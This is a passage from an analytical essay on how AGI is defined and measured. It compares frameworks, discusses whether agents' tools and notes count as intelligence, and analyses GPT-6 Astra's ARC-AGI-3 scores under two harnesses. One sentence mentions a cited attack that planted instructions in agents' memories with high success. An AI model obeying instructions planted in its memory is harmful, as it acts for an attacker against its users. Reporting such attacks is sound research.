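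Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI more specifically, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and made each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
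| General knowledge | Say what happens if a bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
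| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4, but neither could store new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that even a system that scored 90% overall would be badly impaired if it scored zero on memory storage. The definition's website gives no scores for later models, so neither Astra nor any other model of late 2026 has an official score. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

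An agent that keeps notes is hard to score. If someone mentions an address in the morning, the agent can write it in a file and answer correctly in the evening. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar methods "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. Their examples are long context windows that make up for missing long-term memory, and web search that makes up for unreliable recall. They want to measure the AI's own abilities, though they would accept a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A strict grader could therefore give the agent no credit for its notes, even though it answered correctly.

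The method of adding up the scores also matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities compensate for missing ones. He uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is each ability's score, and p sets how heavily weak scores count. For scores of 100 and 25, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 62.5. At p = 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula and gives 50. At p = −1, the result is 40. Averaging the results for every p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's total to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

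These figures depend partly on a technical choice. A single zero would reduce the stricter averages to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different number would give a different total. Still, how an agent's notes are treated could matter. If the notes raised memory storage from 0% to 30% of the human level, the original total would rise by only three points, while Fourati's would rise much more.

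Google DeepMind published a second approach in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. They count tool use as a distinct ability within generation.

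Testers would give the same private tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. In some fields, this sample is easier to beat than skilled adults are. The typical adult can't program, so even a mediocre coding agent would beat most of the sample at programming.

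Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. But they admit that search can spoil a test, since a system that looks up historical events shows that it can search, not that it remembers them. Many of the tests the framework needs also don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Several of these matter a lot for long jobs, in which an agent has to stick to a plan and notice its own mistakes.

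### The verdicts on agents

| Definition | Model or whole system? | Results or efficiency of learning? | What it implies for a tool-using agent of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Whole system | Results, though fast learners earn more reward | More or less intelligent, with no line for AGI and no way to compute the exact score |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Whole system, with an allowance for what developers built in | Efficiency of learning | AGI only if it learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do |
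| OpenAI's charter | Whole system | Results | AGI only if it outperforms people at most valuable work with little supervision |
| Morris and colleagues | Whole system | Results, including on tasks that involve learning | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI needs evidence across most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mainly the AI's own abilities, without workarounds | Results, with memory storage as one ability of ten | No published score; the verdict depends heavily on whether notes count as memory |
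| Burnell and colleagues | Whole system, with the same tools for people | Results, with learning as one faculty of ten | No verdict until testers have covered all ten faculties |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | The model is enough | Results, mainly their breadth | Already AGI before it had tools |

Most of these definitions are older than present agents, so the answers about those agents are partly inferred from each definition's wording. The first premise is most plausible under the definitions that measure results, but only if the work covers about as wide a range as human cognitive work. Success at one kind of job doesn't satisfy any definition in the table.

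### Whether generality came before agents

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models were already AGI. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up tasks from a few examples or none. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language."

Agüera y Arcas argues that although a model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word, it has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world to do that well. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly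 separated in language models.

If he is right, agents add competence but not generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores fit this view, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. However, a model without tools can explain how to book a tennis court but can't book one. His view is convincing if generality means the range of subjects a model can reason about, but less so if it means the range of jobs a system can finish.

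Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but think a system must also meet a minimum level of performance. If a model can write code but often gets it wrong, they don't consider it general enough. They classify the systems that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind as Emerging AGI, and place OpenAI's definition at about the Virtuoso level. Much of this dispute is therefore about how well a general system must perform to count as AGI.

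Better performance wouldn't answer Joscha Bach's objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power for the simplest query. Adding tools doesn't change how much a model had to read in training. Bach's concern is close to Chollet's, but he sets a higher standard, describing a system that has read far less than people and learns much better than they do. No human meets that standard, so it is a reasonable goal for research but a poor minimum for human-level intelligence. ARC Prize avoids this problem by requiring systems to match people.

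Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is harder to assess because researchers disagree about how to define creativity, which is why Burnell and colleagues left it out of their ten faculties. A common definition requires a result to be new and of high quality, but judgements of quality are subjective. By that definition, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof looks creative, though it came from a stronger model than the one Goertzel had tried. The definition quoted above from his 2007 book doesn't mention creativity, but it does include learning to solve new problems, and on that point he is closer to Chollet and Bach.

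### Same facts, different verdicts

People could agree on what a coding agent can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose it fixes software faults as well as a professional and can discuss almost any subject, but forgets what it learned on a job if someone deletes its notes, and trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Agüera y Arcas would call it AGI because it can discuss almost any subject. Hendrycks and colleagues would hesitate because of its memory, and Chollet would hesitate because of the amount of training text. An employer might care only about how well it fixes software. Another month of testing might not change any of these positions, since everyone already agrees on the facts.

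*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) does something similar with a real dispute. It applies five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family that measures performance on tasks supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability test and Chollet's definition did not, and the claim couldn't be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact results are only illustrative. But the paper argues convincingly that the definitions disagree because they measure different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

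He also draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described concepts such as art and democracy as essentially contested. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about such words because applying them also expresses approval. Calling a system intelligent partly praises it, so more evidence about what it can do may not end the disagreement.

Some of these definitions are still better than others. A useful definition lets people tell when a system falls short of it. Sequoia's "ability to figure things out" doesn't, because it sets no standard, and neither does Legg and Hutter's formula, which is exact but gives a number that nobody can compute. A definition should also give sensible answers in easy cases. A profit target could count a narrow product as AGI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records another definition that requires AI to be better than the smartest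 humans at every human cognitive skill, which describes superintelligence and would exclude every person alive.

Who chose the standard also matters. Aguilera Briones examines who wrote each definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who can check it and who can change it. A company that sells AI may still write a good definition, but a public authority shouldn't let the company decide alone when its product meets that definition.

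Among the definitions that pass these checks, the best choice depends on the question. OpenAI's is best for asking whether AI could replace most workers, the ten-ability test for finding out what a model lacks, and ARC Prize's for judging how a system will cope with a task its developers never anticipated. Todd recommends avoiding the term "AGI" where possible and naming a specific ability, such as automating AI research. He also gives a reason to keep the human level as the threshold for AGI. An AI that can do only part of what people do makes workers more productive, as other tools have, but one that can do almost everything would be more like a large increase in the number of workers.

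## Whether tools and memory belong to the intelligence being judged

Most definitions of AGI apply to whole systems, but they rarely include a reason for counting a notebook or a search engine as part of the system. The argument for AGI needs such a reason because, under its second premise, a system gets credit for whatever it does using tools, memory and other models. The question arises even for an agent with a single model, which may look up facts, use a code interpreter for arithmetic and rely on notes from last week. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an ability that a bare model lacks may appear once the model has a harness, so two studies of the same weights can reach different conclusions.

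### The case for judging the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give three reasons for testing the system as a whole. First, testing the model separately is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Codex's encrypted summaries, which the harness stores but can't read, are an example. Second, results for the model alone would be weak evidence of how the system performs in use. Third, the human brain also has specialised modules, and nobody tests them one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

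The first two reasons are about measurement. They explain why a test of the whole system is more useful, but they don't establish that every ability it finds is a form of intelligence. The comparison with the brain gives more support to that claim, but it is imperfect because a developer can replace an agent's search engine in an afternoon, while a person can't replace their visual cortex.

Burnell and colleagues admit that if testers judge whole systems, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by restricting tools, so that they know which mental process they are measuring. For AI, Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide whether to restrict tools, as long as human participants get the same ones.

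Giving people the same tools as the agent makes the comparison fair, but this rule becomes strange when the tool is another AI. An agent that can call GPT-5 would have to compete with people who can also call GPT-5, and many of them would have it answer the question for them.

Chang (2026) argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* that a language model alone can't be AGI because it only stores and completes patterns. It also needs a layer that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, records commitments between sessions, and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. If he is right, researchers should test the whole system rather than the model alone. But his view doesn't support the claim that AGI has arrived, since an ordinary harness does only part of what this layer would do.

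### Workarounds that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard long contexts and web search as "capability contortions" that hide weak memory. They argue that putting an entire codebase into a model's context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

They argue that search hides the model's unreliable recall and, more seriously, its lack of a memory of its own that grows with private conversations and experience. They warn that such workarounds can create "a brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. They discuss only memory and recall, so they leave open whether using a code interpreter to do a model's arithmetic is also a contortion.

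"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warns that tools can hide an AI system's weaknesses. But engineers measure an engine's horsepower with its turbocharger attached, even though the turbocharger compensates for the limits of the cylinders. A workaround that keeps working under heavy use is hard to distinguish from an ordinary part. The warning matters most when someone generalises from a test, because an agent that answers questions about treaties by searching the web may still fail when a user asks about a conversation that no website records.

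### Otto's notebook

In their 1998 essay *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside it. They use the example of the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape in the head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often turn it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit.

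Their best-known example is about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They identify four features that make the notebook part of his memory:

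- he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
- he can get the information easily;
- he automatically accepts what he finds there;
- he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. An agent's notes can have all four, depending on the harness. The agent always has its notes if the harness loads them at the start of every session, but if it has to decide to search a folder, it may act without looking. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a model with an indexed file store as "a different cognitive system", but only while the model consults the store, so a model that ignores the store because it already "knows" the answer doesn't qualify.

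*Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds a speed requirement. Reading from a store inside the agent's own process takes about 100 microseconds, and the paper treats that store as potentially part of the agent's memory. Reading from a store across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, and the paper treats that store as an external tool. This requirement is stricter than Clark and Chalmers's original theory. They imagine a woman called Lucy, whose memory has a slow connection to the rest of her brain, and conclude that she still believes what she can retrieve. The network store is also faster than using a button to rotate a Tetris piece, another of their examples.

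Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of assuming that anything closely connected to a thinker must be part of the thinking. A nerve connects to the muscle it controls without being part of that muscle. They say that whether a process counts as thinking depends on the nature of the process, and propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook don't meet this condition because they get their meaning only from the conventions of English.

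In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers that it would be just as absurd to say that a single neuron in a monkey's brain thinks it sees a spiral, even though the neuron is part of a monkey that can see one. He also imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have read. The words on those pages get their meaning from convention, but he expects most people to accept the images as part of the Martians' memory.

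This is a good answer to the joke, because a part of a thinking system doesn't have to think. But the answer doesn't settle which connections are close enough to make a tool part of the system. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the accusation of a fallacy, but they hold that thinking extends across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents. An agent that checks and corrects a tool's results does something at least similar, while a pipeline that passes on whatever it receives does not.

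Anyone who excludes an agent's notes because they depend on convention may have to exclude the model's written reasoning too, since that text depends on the same conventions. An agent also has no obvious boundary like the skull, since its earlier reasoning, a tool's output and a saved note can all reach the model as text in its context window.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, tools don't necessarily make an agent more intelligent. The notebook lets Otto remember an address as well as Inga does, but it doesn't help him work out what to do there. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a later version of the theory, in which tools can complement the brain without working like it. That version suits search engines and code interpreters better, but it applies equally to people, most of whom carry a phone. If tools extend minds, a fair comparison is between an agent with its tools and a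 person with theirs.

### Four cases

A shopkeeper uses a calculator to find that 392 coats at £48.17 each cost £18,882.64. The calculator does the multiplication, but the shopkeeper knows that the problem requires it, enters the right numbers and would notice if the answer were £188. The shopkeeper therefore deserves credit for pricing the order, but not for mental arithmetic. The philosopher Gertler restates Clark and Chalmers's argument using a calculator that its owner keeps clipped on at all times. This makes the calculator more dependable but doesn't change which part of the work it does.

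Credit is harder to assign when a person telephones experts. Suppose a landlord asks an engineer whether a wall is safe to remove, asks a lawyer whether the lease allows it, and acts on their answers. Clark and Chalmers think that another person, such as an accountant we trust, rely on and can easily reach, can in principle hold some of our beliefs for us. But the landlord couldn't answer a follow-up question about the wall or notice if the engineer was confidently wrong. The landlord gets credit for knowing whom to ask and for combining the answers, but the engineering ability belongs to the engineer. The small Orchestrator model, which could pass hard questions to GPT-5, was in much the landlord's position.

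A switchboard connected to a thousand narrow solvers might look more general than either person. One solver translates Danish, another plays draughts, another reads chest X-rays, and a fixed rule sends each request to one of them. The stronger objection to calling this system general is that the whole system can't do anything outside its thousand fields. Objecting that no solver is general by itself isn't enough, as Clark's neuron shows. Like any router, the switchboard also can't combine skills, such as reading an X-ray and then explaining it in Danish, and a thousand fields make 499,500 pairs. Whether better coordination could turn specialists into a general system is a separate question.

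Suppose that a model receives data from an old weather station in an undocumented format. It guesses the structure, writes a program to read the files, compares the temperatures with published records and fixes the program until they match. The program is a tool, but the model had the ability to make it. If a developer had put the same program in the harness beforehand, the temperatures would be just as accurate, but they would be evidence of the developer's skill.

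### Three tests

These cases suggest three ways to decide whether a part should count. Testers can remove the part and see what the system can still do, find out who built the part, or test the whole system in an unfamiliar field without letting developers change anything.

| Case | What remains without the part | Who built the part | Can the system handle a new field unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|
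| Person with a calculator | Everything except fast, accurate arithmetic | A manufacturer, for arithmetic in general | Yes, given time to learn |
| Person who telephones experts | Judgement about what to ask | The experts acquired their own skills | Yes, if the person can learn it or find an expert |
| Switchboard over narrow solvers | The other 999 fields | Engineers, one field at a time | No |
| Model that writes its own tool | The ability to write it again | The model | Often, if it can check its work |

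Clark and Chalmers say that a system's competence drops when it loses an external component, just as it would if it lost part of its brain, and they treat the component as part of the system. Someone who distrusts workarounds would conclude instead that an ability which disappears with a tool never belonged to the AI. The drop in performance can't settle this disagreement. A person who loses part of their brain may lose part of their intelligence, but an agent can do nothing without electricity, and electricity isn't part of its intelligence.

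Removing a part therefore measures how much a system depends on it. Testing whether the system can recover is more informative. The shopkeeper can multiply on paper and the model can write its program again, but the switchboard can't replace a solver that it loses.

Under Chollet's rule, systems earn no credit for abilities their developers built in, so it matters who built each part. Researchers have recently tested this with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that files curated by people raised pass rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks and 18 agent configurations. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey that reviews the benchmark's early results, files that models wrote for themselves lowered the rate by 1.3 points, so the useful know-how at that stage came from people.

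By October 2026, *Skill∞* (2026) had reported a different result on SkillsBench. Agents passed 45.5% of tasks without skill files, 42.9% with files that models had simply written for themselves, 56.4% with files curated by people, and 60.7% with files optimised by an automatic procedure. People designed that procedure but didn't write the resulting instructions. If credit goes to whoever built the part, much of the credit for this kind of improvement had moved from people to the system in less than a year.

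Choosing the right skill file is also part of the work, and a test that supplies the file at the start leaves that part out. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell again when they had to search a collection of about 34,000. With the search, Claude passed 40.1% of tasks and Kimi, a Chinese model, passed 33.5%, even though the collection included the curated files.

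A part's origin can't settle whether it belongs to the intelligence, however, because people also think with things they didn't invent. The shopkeeper learned arithmetic from a teacher. A model's weights come from engineers and human-written text, so a strict rule about origin would mean the model had no abilities of its own. A more reasonable criterion is whether someone built the part for the task being tested. A file containing the solution to one puzzle is like a leaked exam paper, whereas a blank notes file can help with almost any task.

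Testing a system in a field that is new to it avoids most arguments about whether its tools and memory belong to its intelligence. Developers can include any tools they like, but they must then leave the system alone. Notes and tools count as part of the intelligence if they help with work that nobody prepared them for. This fits the emphasis in Goertzel's 2007 book on learning to solve new problems.

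Models are trained on text about nearly every established subject, so it is hard to find a field that is new to them. People need time, textbooks and teachers when they change fields, so a fair test would give the system the manual that a new employee gets and time to practise, but it wouldn't let an engineer rewrite the harness after the first failure. The test would also need to cover several fields, because a system that learns a new board game may still fail at an unfamiliar branch of law.

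Passing would show that the whole system is general, but not which part is responsible. That is acceptable for a claim that an agent is AGI, since the claim is about the whole system. The result is less helpful to someone who plans to put the model in another harness, because the model may do much worse there, as OpenAI's scores on puzzle games showed.

### Whether notes are learning

Memory is the hardest example because an agent may write its own notes, but anyone with access to the files can delete them. Greg Brockman considers it a detail whether memories are stored in a model's weights or in a scratchpad. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) treats the difference as fundamental and compares an agent to a person who writes a lesson in a diary. The diary helps only if its owner opens it at the right moment, whereas a person who has absorbed the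 lesson can use it in any situation.

An agent that only keeps notes doesn't change its weights, so Xu and colleagues call it a "well-organized novice" and propose testing it without its notes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly points out that a shopping list doesn't enlarge anyone's biological memory.

Xu and colleagues also calculate when notes would be a less efficient way to learn than training. Suppose a company sells 100 products and has its own rule for which two can go in the same parcel. That makes N = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. The agent has notes on n of them and gets those right. For the other pairs, it has to work out the answer from the examples in its notes, with accuracy of at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most:

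n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T, the agent therefore needs notes on at least this many pairs:

n = N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

If a is 60% and the target is 90%, the agent needs notes on three-quarters of the pairs, or 3,713. With 200 products, it needs notes on 14,925 pairs, about four times as many. If a suitable model learned the rule through training, the number of examples it needed would depend on how complicated the rule is, not directly on the number of pairs.

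The calculation assumes that the model is bad at inferring the rule from its notes. If it can read a few examples and get 90% of new pairs right, a is already at the target and notes have no disadvantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that they haven't compared the two methods in a leading model with equal computing power, and that existing comparisons favour training on some tasks and retrieval on others. Their claim that notes work less well doesn't hold in every case, though their point that the model itself hasn't changed does.

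*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the opposing answer. It accepts that the model is frozen but considers the whole system's policy, which is the rule that connects situations to actions. The system retrieves a skill from memory, and the model acts on it. When feedback changes the stored skills, the system acts differently in the same situation, so its policy has changed even though the weights have not. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also treats memories and skill libraries as ways to keep learning outside the weights. This is compatible with the approach of Burnell and colleagues, who want AI systems to retain new knowledge over time but think tests should measure how well a system remembers, regardless of the mechanism.

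In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours, with instructions that encouraged curiosity but set no task. Every hour the software cleared each agent's context and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over. The researchers then gave these agents four one-hour goals and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents with blank memory files.

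| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with blank notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
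| Build the tallest single tower | Similar results | Similar results |

The island starts with only enough blocks for two of the five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals didn't change. Six agents also found they could throw a block much higher in the middle of a jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on that technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

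Cloos and colleagues take these results as evidence that the agents learned by writing. Xu and colleagues could reply that the agents lost the skill when they lost their notes, as a person who relied on a diary would if someone took it away. But a person would also lose a skill if someone could erase the relevant memory from their brain, so withholding the notes is another test of how much the agents depend on them. The agents learned in the ordinary sense, because experience improved what they could do later, although the model they ran on did not learn.

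Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased the note. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of his memory, but that trust would also mislead him if he wrote down the wrong address. Other people may also tamper with the notes. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that planted instructions in agents' memories with a success rate of 98.2%. But a person can find and delete a false note much more easily than a false belief in a model's weights.

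The island experiment doesn't show how far such learning transfers, because the agents practised and took the tests in the same world. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. Agents would first encounter a set of concepts one at a time, then face problems that combine them in new ways. Some agents would keep examples in their notes, some would condense them into written rules, some would update their weights, and some would use a mixture. All would have the same base model and the same amounts of experience and computing. Xu and colleagues say that if agents with frozen weights consistently did as well as the others in some field, notes alone might be enough there.

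## One model, two harnesses: the ARC-AGI-3 results

One way to judge a whole system is to give it work that nobody prepared it for and leave it alone. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Jensen Huang cited to investors in August, does this with small video games. In September the benchmark's makers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at best in one and 99.9% in the other, although neither harness gave it any information about how to play.

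### The games and the scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, each with several levels. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan a route on which the ghost will hold a switch open. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

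Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. It reserves another 55 games for its own competition.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and doesn't imply that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

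The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. For each level it is:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the AI made, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as a move. An AI that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels, an AI that matched people on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it had instead used twice as many moves on those three levels, it would score 10%.

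Because the score squares efficiency, a moderate gain in efficiency can look dramatic. A system that completes the same levels with 42% fewer moves triples its score.

### What the official harness discarded

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5, for instance, identified that one game involved mirror images but kept returning to other theories, such as Tetris and Pong.

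In July OpenAI found that the harness was partly responsible, because it discarded the model's earlier reasoning and oldest moves. When OpenAI changed two settings to fix this, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. Lost reasoning might also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions, though ARC Prize observed that behaviour in a test mode that drew out fuller explanations.

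OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but François Chollet largely accepted its argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

It is less clear that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% a few days earlier. Opus 5's official score came from the semi-private games, and in the official harness Sol had scored lower on those (7.8%) than on the public games. It is also uncertain which set is harder. The technical report calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

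### Astra's scores in September

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. By default, ARC Prize gives models no code interpreter, web search or other extra tools.

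ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
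| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness at every setting, and cost less to run. Even with reasoning effort set to none, its adapter score was 34 points above its best Standard score. The small differences among the adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

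The bottom row complicates OpenAI's explanation from July. With reasoning effort at none, the adapter should have had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the score was still 61.5 points higher with it. So keeping a usable history of the game must also matter a great deal. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. It may have reasoned in its visible replies instead, where the harness could keep that reasoning for later turns.

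At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected an AI to need much more exploration than a person, even in games it could finish. Instead, leading models tend to either fail a game or, once they understand how it works, play it about as efficiently as people.

People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize's measure counts how much experience a player needs and does not include the cost of computing.

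### The comparison with 7.8%

The most widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so part of the gap is due to the new harness rather than the new model. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

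The score rose 92.1 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. Using a better model in the same harness added 54.9 points, and moving that model to the adapter added the other 37.2. The split would be different if the harness had changed first, since Sol also gained from better memory on the public games. Either way, Astra is a very large improvement on Sol. Readers could easily make the same mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column.

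### Whose ability the adapter showed

The best reason to credit Astra with the 99.9% is that the adapter provided continuity but no advice. OpenAI developed these settings for its ordinary products, and they don't describe a grid, a level or a way to explore.

Other harnesses contribute much more. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which takes no intelligence. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng and colleagues reran the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and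 kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain. But much of the difference between 38% and 95% probably comes from what the engineers knew about how to approach such games.

That kind of knowledge may not transfer to other games. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

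Astra did some of what Schema prescribes without instructions from a harness. It invented a compact notation for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The technical report had predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside the models.

The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize says it tries to test people and AI by the same procedure, but a harness that erases a model's reasoning after every move fits poorly with that aim.

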